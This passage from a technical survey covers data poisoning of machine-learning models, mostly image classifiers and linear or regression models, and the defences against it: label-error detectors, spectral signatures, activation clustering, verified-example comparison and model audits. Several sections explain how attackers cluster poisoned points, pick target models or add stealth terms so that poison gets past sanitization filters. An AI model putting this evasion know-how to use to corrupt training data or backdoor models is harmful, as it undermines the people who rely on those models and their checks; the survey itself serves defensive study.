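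It did much worse in the *SAGE* experiments, where it found on average between 19 and 219 of 500 poisoned images, depending on the attack and the size of the perturbation. Peri and colleagues had blended a faint copy of the target into each poisoned image and counted only attacks that worked without a defence. *SAGE* limited the perturbations to at most 8 to 22 brightness levels, so many images probably stayed closer to their own class. The method found more poisoned images as the limit rose. Even when it found only a few, removing them was often enough to make the attack fail. For Bullseye Polytope at 8 levels, it found about 65 of the 500 images, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 20%.

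The vote can also fail when the target's class is small. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that most poisoned images passed the vote when they outnumbered the examples of that class in the victim's data.

### Labels with a high loss

A defender can also use the training loss. The logarithmic loss is 0.1 if a model gives a picture's label a probability of 90%, and 3.9 if the probability is 2%. A high loss therefore suggests a wrong label, but a wrong label that the model has memorised can have a low loss.

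Whether mislabelled examples have a high loss depends on when the defender measures it. In the experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes, the network memorised random wrong labels only after it had learned the digits, so the loss on those examples would have been high early in training and low by the end.

Dey and Islam measured the loss of a fully trained model on FLIP's labels and got an AUROC of 0.893 for the truck attack and 0.757 for the dog attack. To catch 90% of the flips, a defender would have had to delete 14,382 clean images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack, out of 48,500.

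Confident Learning, a widely used method for finding label errors, reduces the effect of memorisation by training on part of the data and predicting the labels of the rest, in rotation. It then sets a threshold for each class equal to the average probability the model gives that class on examples labelled with it. If the average for dogs is 0.7, an image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 is a suspected dog. Separate thresholds allow for classes that the model generally predicts with less confidence. The method assumes that the model has learned the classes well enough for its confident disagreements with the labels to indicate errors.

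The detector had an AUROC of 0.959 on the dog attack. But after Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 most suspicious images and retrained, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time, compared with 95% without a defence.

Once a model has learned a trigger, loss does little to reveal the poisoned examples, because the trigger makes the attacker's label easy to predict. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by training their classifier only on trusted images, but their check still caught only about a fifth of the relabelled images.

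### Distance from the class centre

A simpler score measures how far an example lies from the average of its class:

$$s(x,y) = \|x-\mu_y\|$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the average of all examples labelled $y$, in pixels or in feature space. This assumes that each class forms one compact group and that poisoned examples lie outside it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* describes this score and several variants, one of which measures the distance from an example to its nearest neighbours, regardless of their labels.

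Measuring each example's distance from the centre of its labelled class can miss a flipped label if the class is spread out in a direction that doesn't help tell the classes apart. Suppose two classes have their centres 10 units apart from left to right, but each stretches 30 units up and down. A flipped example from the middle of the other class is 10 units from the centre of the class it is labelled as, closer than many clean examples. The "slab" score measures distance only along the line between the two centres. This ignores the vertical spread, so the flipped example stands out.

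Dey and Islam scored each image by subtracting its similarity to its own class centre from its similarity to the best-matching centre. An image labelled "cat" with a similarity of 0.6 to the cat centre and 0.8 to the dog centre scores 0.2. More than 90% of images score zero because their own class matches best. In the truck attack, this score, computed from the same public features as before, caught 90% of the flips but also wrongly flagged 69 clean images. In the dog attack, the number of clean images flagged rose to 2,082, since cats and dogs look more alike.

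Measuring distance from the centre worked less well against targeted perturbations. In the experiment by Peri and colleagues, this method found 395 of the 800 feature-collision images, while the neighbour vote removed almost all of them.

### Unusual directions and clusters

A trigger gives a group of images something in common, and detectors can look for the group instead of judging each image separately. The method in Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, starts by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, it takes the network's features, subtracts their average, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

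$$\tau_i = \big((f(x_i)-\bar f\,)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains.

This works because a separate group of images adds variance. Let $q$ be the share of the class that is poisoned and $\Delta$ the difference between the average features of clean and poisoned images. The mixture adds $q(1-q)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance in the direction of $\Delta$. If the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction and the poisoned group is 10 units away, a poisoned share of 10% adds 9, which makes the direction of $\Delta$ by far the most variable. The average scores are then about 2 for clean images and 82 for poisoned ones.

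A share of 1% adds only about 1. If the clean images vary more than that in some other direction, for example because half of them show the animal from the side, the method may choose that direction and miss the poison. Tran and colleagues proved that the groups can be separated if $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/q$, where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance within each group. That requires a gap of 7.7 standard deviations at 10% poison and 24.5 at 1%. (Smaller gaps can also work, since this is a guarantee and not a minimum.)

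They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images, with small marks and changed labels, to a class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 2%. That attack had also been the least successful of the 16 before the removal. A trigger that the network learns poorly probably leaves a weaker trace. The method didn't work when applied directly to pixels, because the natural variation between images hid the trigger.

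The defender also has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples per class, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a guess of 500, it would remove 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 7,500 in total, to catch at most 500 poisoned images in a single class.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for a separate cluster instead. They take the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, reduce them to a few dimensions and split each class into two clusters. The algorithm produces two clusters even in a clean class, so the defender needs another way to tell whether the class is poisoned. In clean classes, the clusters tended to be about the same size, while in a class with 10% poison, one would hold about 10% of the images. The defender can also retrain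 without one cluster and see how the new model classifies it, though this takes more computation. A cluster of stop signs with stickers, labelled as speed limits, would mostly be classified as stop signs.

This assumes that the poison forms its own cluster and makes up less than half of the class. Poisoned examples with a subtle trigger may not form a separate cluster. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a related clustering method couldn't separate poisoned CIFAR-10 images well when the trigger was a single pixel.

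SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to keep natural variation from hiding the poison. It estimates how the clean images in a class vary, using statistics that a minority of poisoned images can't shift much. It then rescales the features so that this variation is equal in every direction. In the example with 1% poison, a natural variance of 4 in some other direction would shrink to 1, while the variance along the poisoned direction would stay near 2 and become the largest.

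In Dey and Islam's tests, SPECTRE reduced FLIP's success in the truck attack from 99.7% to 1.0%, but it had to delete 20% of every class, or 10,000 images. Catching 90% of the flips meant also deleting 8,555 clean images with SPECTRE, 8,630 with activation clustering and 11,145 with spectral signatures. In the dog attack, SPECTRE and spectral signatures didn't catch 90% even after deleting half of every class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also found SPECTRE inconsistent, since it separated poisoned images from clean ones on house numbers but not on CIFAR-10.

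Correct labels sometimes hide a backdoor from these methods. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a class of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned but correctly labelled. The method flagged 135 images, and for most pairs of classes none of them were poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have found about 17 poisoned images, so the poisoned images were less unusual than the clean ones. In *SAGE*'s experiments, where the attacker poisoned 500 images, activation clustering reduced the success of Narcissus from 91% to 4%, but it had almost no effect on three attacks that use simpler triggers on carefully chosen images.

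### Comparison with verified examples

The method in *SAGE* starts with a few examples that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments there were only 22, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. That is far too few to train a classifier, so the method compares every other image directly with these. It computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

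where $G$ is the verified set, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of two images in feature space. The scale $\tau$ controls how much more the closest examples count. If the two poisoned examples have weights of 3 and 2, and the 20 clean ones add up to 4, the score is 5/9, or 0.56. The defender removes anything that scores 0.5 or more.

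SAGE takes its features from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a different set of images, so the poison can't influence them. Against three targeted attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. EPIC, which needs no verified examples, also reduced the success rate to 5% in one of these tests, but it removed 20,174 images where SAGE removed 897.

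SAGE was less effective against backdoors with correct labels. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, and the rates of the three simpler triggers from about 90–94% to 27–46%.

The method assumes that at least two poisoned examples from the same attack have already been found, and finding them may be the hardest part. *SAGE* cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with perturbed inputs and correct labels. Picking the method's clean examples at random instead of evenly across the classes raised the number of clean images removed from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

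### Tests of the model or the whole dataset

Some tests can detect poisoning without identifying the poisoned examples. The simplest measures accuracy on trusted clean data, which reveals random flips in some models but rarely reveals a backdoor. It can also miss flips that affect only a rare class, such as the trucks in *Poisoned Acoustics*. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would have revealed that attack, provided the test set contained enough trucks.

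Accuracy can also be suspiciously high. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that the noise from four attacks meant to make data unlearnable was so regular that a linear model could tell the classes apart almost perfectly from the noise alone. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) turned this into a test in which the defender trains a very simple model on the dataset and treats the data as poisoned if the model fits more than 70% of the labels. A linear model fitted 46.5% of the labels in clean CIFAR-10, but 99.99% when the error-minimising noise from the previous section was added. With the robust version of that noise, the linear model fitted only 78%, but a two-layer network fitted more than 99%, compared with 57% on clean data.

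The test relies on clean data being hard for a simple model, which isn't true of every dataset. Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression model classified 90% of clean handwritten digits correctly, so a limit of 70% would wrongly flag that dataset as poisoned.

Zhu, Yu and Gao also tried making every image much brighter or darker, which destroys much of the real content but leaves the noise usable. A network trained on the shifted images reached 98% to 100% accuracy on five kinds of perturbed data, compared with 49% on clean data. With 60% of the images perturbed, the darker version still gave at least 73%, but with 40% perturbed, some attacks fell below the 70% detection threshold. This weakness is less serious because such noise does little damage when much of the dataset is clean.

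People who download a finished model can't inspect its training data. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require that data. LoRA retrains a large model with less compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. For each class, the auditor trains a set of added weights to make the model predict that class, then measures how large the change is and how well it lines up with the existing weights. The test assumes that a backdoor's target class will need a smaller and better-aligned change than the others, because the backdoor has already taught the model a shortcut to that class.

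The auditor runs the test twice, once with a small set of clean images and once with images generated from the model. If both runs point to the same class, the auditor accepts that class. Otherwise, the auditor widens the search to several classes.

When Arazzi and Nocera poisoned 20% of the training data with changed labels, the test identified the target class 87% of the time. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, it flagged about three of the ten classes on average, and these included the target 42% of the time, not much better than the 31% expected from guessing. It also wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean models.

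Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor, was the hardest case, and no method that Arazzi and Nocera tried reliably identified its target class. On three of four types of CIFAR-10 network, both runs of their own test pointed to the wrong class. The wider lists, of two to four classes, included the target on three of the four networks, while random lists of the same length would include it on about one. This is weak evidence because there were only four networks. Arazzi and Nocera attribute the failure to the correct labels, which they say keep the model from learning a route from another class's images to the target class.

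### Which attacks leave which traces

The table gives the results by attack. A dash means none of the experiments described so far measured that combination. For the clean-label backdoors, the columns on clusters and verified examples show the attack success rate after removal and retraining, so lower is better.

| Attack | Neighbours' labels | High loss | Distance from centre | Direction or cluster | Verified examples | Model or dataset test |
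| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips | Strong in theory: with 20% flips, 25 neighbours of one class are wrong once in 2,700 votes | Strong early (96% not yet fitted), weak late (98% memorised) | – | – | – | Accuracy on digits falls by 0.75 to 7 points |
| Chosen flips | Strong: AUROC 0.97–0.99 | Moderate: AUROC 0.76–0.89 | Strong: AUROC 0.95–0.996 | Expensive: over 8,500 clean images lost | – | Can be absent: no fall in accuracy with 48 truck labels flipped |
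| Patch, changed label | – | Moderate: 20 of 100 among the 300 worst | – | Strong: at most 57 of 250 missed | – | Accuracy almost unchanged; LoRA test finds 87% of targets |
| Patch or faint trigger, correct label | – | Weak: the trigger keeps the loss low | – | Varies: 4% to 94% | Moderate: 13% to 46% | LoRA test wrong on 3 of 4 networks |
| Targeted perturbation | Varies: 799 of 800, or 19 to 219 of 500 | – | Moderate: 395 of 800 | – | Strong: at least 480 of 500 | Accuracy falls by 0.2 points |
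| Spoiling noise | – | Absent: the noise lowers the loss | – | – | – | Strong: linear model fits 99.99%, against 46.5% for clean data |

The experiments used different datasets and amounts of poison, so small differences between cells mean little. Chosen flips look easy to detect here partly because the figures for neighbours and class centres come from features that the flipped labels couldn't affect. No column covers every attack, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect needs several checks, and each adds false alarms.

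### Why most flagged examples may be clean

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 examples in a training set (1%) are poisoned, and a detector flags 90% of the poisoned examples and 5% of the clean ones. It flags 450 poisoned examples and 2,475 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged examples are poisoned.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, the detector catches a share $t$ of the poison and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean data, the poisoned share of everything flagged is

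$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 0.1% of the data is poisoned instead of 1%, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned drops to less than 2%. Even at 1%, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 clean examples for half of the flagged examples to be poisoned. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee an error rate that low. The detector in the example doesn't achieve it, though a detector that good would normally have an AUROC above 0.92.

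How much these false alarms matter depends on what the defender does next. Deleting 2,475 clean examples from a large dataset may reduce accuracy only slightly, but asking experts to inspect all 2,925 flagged examples is expensive, and accusing whoever supplied them would usually be unfair. The same detector would still flag 2,500 examples if the dataset had no poison, so the number of flagged examples is weak evidence of whether an attack took place.

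*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering can make a minority class or group disappear from the dataset, because unusual examples look like errors. The 50 poisoned examples that the detector missed could still be enough for an attack, since Narcissus needed only 25 on CIFAR-10.

### Honest labelling errors

People mislabel data by accident, and a detector that uses only images and labels can't distinguish these mistakes from deliberate flips. If 1% of the clean examples in the 50,000-example dataset were mislabeled by accident, that would be 495 examples, almost as many as were poisoned. Even a perfect detector of wrong labels would then flag about as many accidental errors as poisoned examples.

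*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) roughly estimates how many suspicious labels ordinary datasets contain by counting "hard-to-learn" examples, whose labels a model gives a low probability throughout training. These made up 633 of 49,123 examples (1.3%) in one text dataset and 430 of 2,337 (18.4%) in a much smaller one. Nobody checked these examples by hand, so some are probably difficult but correctly labeled, and the true error rates could be lower.

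Removing honest errors can be useful in itself. Filtering with Confident Learning improved the model trained on the smaller dataset but not the one trained on the larger, cleaner dataset, although each result comes from a single run. A defender who only wants a better model may therefore not need to know why a label is wrong, but finding out whether somebody attacked the dataset requires other evidence, such as who supplied the labels and whether the errors favour one class.

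## Why are simple attacks easier to detect?

An attacker who ignores the detector usually does the most damage with a few extreme examples, which are the kind most detectors remove. Someone trying to shift a plain average faces the same trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection.

An attacker can raise the mean of 1,000 clean numbers from 0 to 0.3 by adding a few large numbers or many small ones. In this example, the clean numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and the last column assumes that they follow a bell curve.

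| Numbers added | Value of each | Poison rate | Clean numbers at least as far from 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30.3 | 1% | none |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9% | about 1 |
| 300 | 1.3 | 23% | about 194 |

To move the average by $s$ at a poison rate of $\varepsilon$, the poisoned numbers must be of size $s/\varepsilon$, so the fewer there are, the more each one stands out. A filter that removes everything above 3 or below −3 would remove all the poison in the first two rows and only about 3 clean numbers. A filter strict enough to remove the 300 poisoned numbers in the last row would also remove almost a fifth of the clean data.

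The 300 numbers are still detectable as a group. The average of 1,000 clean numbers has a standard error of about 0.03, and the 300 numbers move that average by about ten standard errors. A defender who knew the true average would notice the shift. The average of 100 trusted numbers would also differ from the poisoned average by about three of its own standard errors. A defender can tell from this check that something is wrong with the dataset, but not which numbers to remove.

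When each example has a single measurement, a filter limits the attacker severely. If 3% of the examples are poisoned and the filter removes anything more than 3 units from the centre, the attacker can move the average by at most 0.09. Real examples have many measurements, which weakens this protection. Suppose each example has 100 measurements, all with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Small deviations in 100 directions add up, so almost every clean example lies between 8 and 12 units from the centre. A filter on distance therefore can't use a limit much below 12. If the poisoned 3% all lie 10 units out in the same direction, they shift the average by 0.3, but their distance from the centre is ordinary. The defender could catch them by measuring along that direction, where clean examples rarely go beyond 3 units, but would have to find the direction first.

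In theory, the error of many traditional robust methods grows with the square root of the number of measurements. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang) connects this to how little poisoned data its attacks need.

### A point's pull on a model

The same arithmetic applies to a trained model, with gradients in place of distances. For the kinds of model in this section's simpler experiments, training ends where the gradients of all the examples cancel. If the attacker wants the model to end up with parameters $\theta'$, the poison has to satisfy

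$$\sum_{\text{poisoned}} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta') = -\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta')$$

apart from a term for any penalty on large weights. An average is the number that minimises the squared distance to the data, so it fits this pattern. At 0.3, the 1,000 clean numbers pull the average back towards 0 with a total force of 300. Ten numbers at 30.3 balance this by pulling with a force of 30 each, 100 numbers at 3.3 with a force of 3 each, and 300 numbers at 1.3 with a force of 1 each.

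An attacker can therefore keep the pull of each poisoned point small by adding more poisoned points. The attacker can also keep it small by choosing a $\theta'$ that the clean training data pull against only weakly, meaning a model that fits those data almost as well as the best one but does much worse on new inputs.

In logistic regression and support vector machines, an example's gradient is never longer than its input, but an attacker who can place a point anywhere can still give it unlimited influence by placing it far away. A filter that removes distant points limits this influence. A filter that removes points with a high loss has a similar effect, because badly fitted points have the most influence.

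This also explains how 3% poison can cause far more than 3% extra errors. Koh and colleagues point out that if training only counted mistakes, an attacker with 3% of the data could add only about 3 points of error on the training set, because a model could get every poisoned example wrong and add no more error than that. The usual loss functions have no upper limit, so training reduces a few very large losses even when doing so causes many mistakes elsewhere.

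### Adding detection to the attacker's objective

Frederickson and colleagues wrote the trade-off into the attack itself. They started from an attack that Xiao and colleagues published in 2015 against LASSO, a linear method that ignores the inputs it finds least useful. The original attacker moves a poisoned point $x_c$ to wherever it does the most damage $W$. The revised attacker solves

$$\max_{x_c}\; W(x_c) - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c)$$

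where $\Lambda$ measures how easily an outlier detector would flag the point, and $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares about that. With $\phi = 0$, this is the original attack.

The original attack moved the poisoned point outwards until it reached the edge of the region the attacker had allowed. That edge can be arbitrary because some features, such as a word count in an email, have no natural maximum. Frederickson and colleagues mixed two such points with 40 clean examples from each of three datasets, covering spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Three of the four outlier detectors they tried ranked the poisoned points as the most suspicious every time.

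They then used a simple $\Lambda$ that is zero when the poisoned point is within a chosen distance of its nearest neighbour and infinite otherwise. The poisoned points now almost never got the highest score, and most of their scores were unremarkable.

The attack was weaker when the poisoned point stayed close to the clean data. In an artificial example with 50 clean points, one poisoned point lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% when the defender used no filter. When the defender removed points that were too far from their neighbours, the most harmful point an attacker could add was just inside the limit, and it lowered accuracy only to about 94%. The filter didn't catch that point, but it prevented about three quarters of the damage because the attacker couldn't use more harmful positions.

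A strict limit also hurts the defender, because it rejects genuine examples of a new kind when the data change over time. In this experiment, tightening the limit from 5 to 1 improved the worst-case accuracy only from 93.9% to 94.1%, so there was little reason to use the stricter limit.

### Stealthy attacks on regression models

Regression models predict a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker a single dial between damage and stealth:

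$$\max_{D_p}\; \alpha\, L(V;\hat\theta) - (1-\alpha)\, R(D_p)$$

The first term is the poisoned model's loss on clean examples, as in the nested problem from the first section, and $R$ is the risk of detection. An attacker with $\alpha = 1$ cares only about damage, and one with $\alpha = 0.1$ cares mostly about stealth. The researchers rescaled the two terms because otherwise one could be so much larger that changing $\alpha$ would abruptly switch the attacker's priority instead of gradually shifting the balance.

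Their definition of risk is more subtle than "stay close to the clean data". For a single poisoned point, it is proportional to

$$(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

where $r$ is the gap between the point's label and the clean model's prediction, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of that gap for clean points. With $\sigma = 1$, the risk is 64 at a gap of 3 and 9 at a gap of 2, but 0 at a gap of 1. It rises again to 1 for a point exactly on the prediction. Such a point would be safe but useless, because under squared loss it has no pull. The attacker therefore aims for points that are as wrong as an ordinary clean point, and makes them all wrong in a useful direction.

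Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. They poisoned up to 45% of the training data, which they consider realistic when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The three defences in the main comparison were

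- TRIM, which repeatedly keeps the examples that the current model fits best and retrains on them
- Huber regression, which gives large errors less influence
- SEVER, which removes examples with unusual gradients.

Without any defence, stealthier attacks did less damage. But against the stealthiest attacks ($\alpha = 0.1$), most defences left the model with a higher error than no defence. Against attacks that ignored detection, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

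A defence can do harm by removing clean examples. In one artificial example, TRIM deleted several clean points and none of the poisoned ones, which left the fitted line further from the true line than a line fitted to all the points. TRIM deletes the points that fit worst, and here those were the clean points that would have pulled the line back towards the true one.

The defences did poorly partly because of how the researchers set them up. TRIM and SEVER require the defender to choose in advance how many examples to remove, and the researchers chose 40% to cope with the highest poison rates. If 5% of the data is poisoned, at least seven eighths of what such a defence removes is clean. A defender who expected less poison would have removed less and probably lost less accuracy. But this can't fully explain the result, because Huber regression doesn't remove any examples and still did poorly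 on three of the four datasets. Small neural networks were no easier to defend.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need a guess at the amount of poison. BayesClean fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every prediction a range of uncertainty as well as a value. The variance of that range is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \hat\beta^{-1} + x^\top \Sigma\, x$$

The first term is the noise in the labels, estimated from the data. The second term is the uncertainty about the model's weights, described by $\Sigma$, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. BayesClean removes examples whose labels are too far from the prediction relative to $\sigma_*$.

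Poisoned examples that follow a different pattern from the clean ones raise the estimated noise, so the accepted range widens as the poison rate rises. A defence that always deletes a fixed share of the data can't adjust like this. The researchers used the same two cut-offs for every dataset and poison rate.

In an artificial example, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points but still began to miss some of them at a poison rate of about 24%. By then, the poison had probably moved the model so far that clean points fitted it no better than poisoned ones. BayesClean still removed the poison at a poison rate of 30%.

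On the real datasets, BayesClean did about as well as other defences when there was little poison, and better than most of them above 20–30% poison. DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of trusted examples, also did well on three of the four datasets. So BayesClean is mainly useful for a defender who faces a lot of poison and has no trusted data. The attack in these experiments targeted an undefended model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues didn't run the most relevant test, which is an attack designed around BayesClean's range of uncertainty.

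The same trade-off appears in attacks on world models, a newer kind of system that predicts what will happen after each possible action so that a robot can plan. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered up to 10% of the recorded outcomes in the data used to update the model. As in the regression attack, they tried to make each false outcome about as surprising as an ordinary recording.

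On a simulated pushing task, a detector that added up prediction errors over time had an AUROC of 0.864 when the attacker gave stealth little weight, and 0.509, close to guessing, when the attacker gave it a high weight. The stealthy version lowered the robot's score on that task by only 8%, while random changes to the same share of the data lowered it by 17%. But on ten of the twelve tasks, the designed attack did more harm than random changes. Hu and colleagues also found that a version of TRIM made the damage worse on a walking task, and they suspect that it removed clean recordings. They didn't test detectors designed to catch their attack.

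### Attacks built around five filters

The most detailed evidence on classifiers comes from Koh and colleagues (released in 2018, published in a journal in 2021), who trained linear support vector machines on two text datasets. Enron has 4,137 training emails labeled spam or legitimate, each represented by its counts of 5,116 words. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative, represented by counts of 89,527 words. The attacker could add examples equal to 3% of the clean data, about 124 emails or 750 reviews.

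The defender used one of five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. Four of them use scores from the previous section: distance from the class centre, the slab score, training loss and distance from the nearest neighbours. The fifth summarises the data with a few directions and measures how much of each example the summary leaves out.

The attacker didn't know which filter the defender would use and had to get past all five. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged an attack by the filter that worked best against it. By that measure, their strongest attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The same kinds of filter defeated all the earlier attacks they tested, none of which were designed to account for the filters.

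Clustered poisoned points can look normal because some of the filters compare each example with the rest of the data, including the other poisoned examples. The nearest-neighbour filter measured the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, so six poisoned points in the same place each score zero, however far they are from everything else. The filter based on a summary of the data tends to adapt to a cluster by using one of the summary's directions to represent it. The filter based on training loss is also weaker against clusters, since fitting one point fits them all and so reduces the total loss more than fitting an isolated point would. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because an attacker can make the copies slightly different.

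An attack can cluster its poisoned points without becoming weaker. Koh and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression and support vector machines with two classes, two distinct poisoned points, one per class, can achieve anything that a larger set can. This holds if the filter's limits stay fixed and the average of any two points it accepts is also acceptable.

The reason is easiest to see in a support vector machine, where a point that violates the margin has a gradient equal to its input or the negative of its input, depending on the label. Ten such points in one class therefore have the same total gradient as ten copies of their average. The average also passes the filter, because all ten points do. With more classes, the attacker needs more distinct points, up to 90 for ten classes.

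Clustering the poisoned points doesn't help against the two filters that use class centres, because 3% poison hardly moves those centres. The attacker has to look for the most harmful points within these filters' limits. The loss filter is harder to plan for, because the loss depends on a model that the defender hasn't trained yet. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a bad target model in advance that fits the clean data fairly well, then looking for poison that it would also fit well. If the attack succeeds, the defender's model ends up close to the target, so the poisoned examples have a low loss.

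The table shows how much each of these precautions mattered on Enron. It gives the error under the filter that worked best for the defender, except for label flips, which were tested only against the filter based on distance from the class centre.

| Attack with 3% poison | Error on Enron |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 3% |
| Chosen label flips | about 5% |
| Gradual search, poisoned points placed separately | about 11% |
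| Gradual search, poisoned points clustered | 18.3% |
| Repeatedly adding the highest-loss point allowed, no target model | 10.0% |
| The same, with a target model | 23.7% |
| Solving directly for points that produce a target model | 22.5% |

The attack with separate points accounted for the limits of two filters, but two others, the loss filter and the summary filter, removed many of its points. The label flips did little damage even against a single filter, because an attacker who can change only labels has to use the inputs from real emails and can't alter them to increase their influence on the model.

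Computing time wasn't much of an obstacle. Solving directly for the points took 27 seconds, while the gradual search took 286 minutes to reach an error of 17%.

These figures are for an attacker who knows the clean training data, the defender's training procedure and the test examples. When Koh and colleagues hid the test examples from the attacker, the error fell from 23.7% to 19.0% for the strongest attack and from 18.3% to 10.9% for the gradual search. When the defender used a different loss function, or stopped after one pass through the data, the attacks still got past four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. This fits with how the attacks evade that filter, which is by predicting the defender's model.

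With the filter on distance from the class centre, a stronger penalty on large weights generally made the poisoning more harmful, even though such a penalty reduces the influence of any single example. The model was less able to fit the clean and poisoned examples together and made more mistakes on the clean ones.

The dataset mattered even more. The same attack raised the error to 23% on Enron and from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish, but had almost no effect on handwritten 1s and 7s. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more measurements and because a straight boundary separates their classes less cleanly. The handwritten digit dataset has 13,007 training images with only 784 measurements each, and a model trained on clean data misclassifies just 0.7% of the digits.

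With much more poison, the attacker can also corrupt the filter. On the 1s and 7s, 30% poison raised the error by 7.5 points when the attacker accounted for the poison's effect on the filter's limits, but by only 1.1 points when the attacker treated those limits as fixed.

All these results are for linear models, where the attacker can predict fairly well what training will produce. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work as well on neural networks, where a different random starting point can lead to a different model. They also expect that better filters could stop their attacks, and that attackers could then design new ones to get past those filters.

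### Too much poison shows in the model

In the averaging example, adding more points made each one less conspicuous but the group more conspicuous. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found a related pattern in backdoors. They looked for signs of poisoning in the trained model rather than the training data, so the AUROC here is the chance that their detector rates a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one.

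The detector searches for a small pattern that changes the model's answers. Models trained on clean data often have such patterns too, so the detector also repairs a copy of the model. It trains the copy further on a few trusted images while pushing the copy's features away from their old arrangement. A pattern that changes the answers of the original but not the repaired copy suggests a planted trigger.

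| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, patch with wrong labels | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, patch with wrong labels | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, patch with correct labels | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, patch with wrong labels | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, patch with wrong labels | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

With five poisoned images, the backdoor on CIFAR-10 worked more often than not, and the detector did little better than guessing. With 20, the backdoor was almost perfectly reliable but also much easier to detect. Adding more poisoned images after that didn't make it much easier to detect. The patch with correct labels needed 150 times as many images for a similar success rate and was easier to detect in the finished model.

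An attacker might still want to use a lot of poison, because it makes the backdoor harder to remove. A defender who suspects a backdoor can repair the model even if no detector has confirmed it. On CIFAR-10, repairing a model whose training data included 10 poisoned images lowered its clean accuracy by about 1 point. With 2,000 poisoned images, the loss was nearly 2 points. Lukas and Kerschbaum set 2 points as the largest loss a defender would accept. Within that limit, they used 500 trusted images to reduce the success rate of all six published attacks they tested on CIFAR-10 to below 5%. On ImageNet, they needed 2.5% of the training data as trusted images to do the same.

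They also designed an attack against their own defence, which splits the trigger into several pieces and teaches the model each piece on different images. It still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, but the detector found it easily. They didn't find any poisoning attack that both survived repair and avoided detection. An attacker who controlled the whole training process did better, succeeding at least 75% of the time after repair and keeping the detector's AUROC to at most 0.66.

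The finding is encouraging for defenders, but Lukas and Kerschbaum tried only one poisoning attack designed against their defence, and a more thorough search might find a more effective attack. Most of the repair results also come from a single run.

### What makes an attack simple

An attack is simple here if the attacker's objective leaves out the detector, however advanced the mathematics. The attack that Frederickson and colleagues easily detected used gradients to find the most damaging position for each point. With more computing power, it would only have located the edge of the allowed region more precisely.

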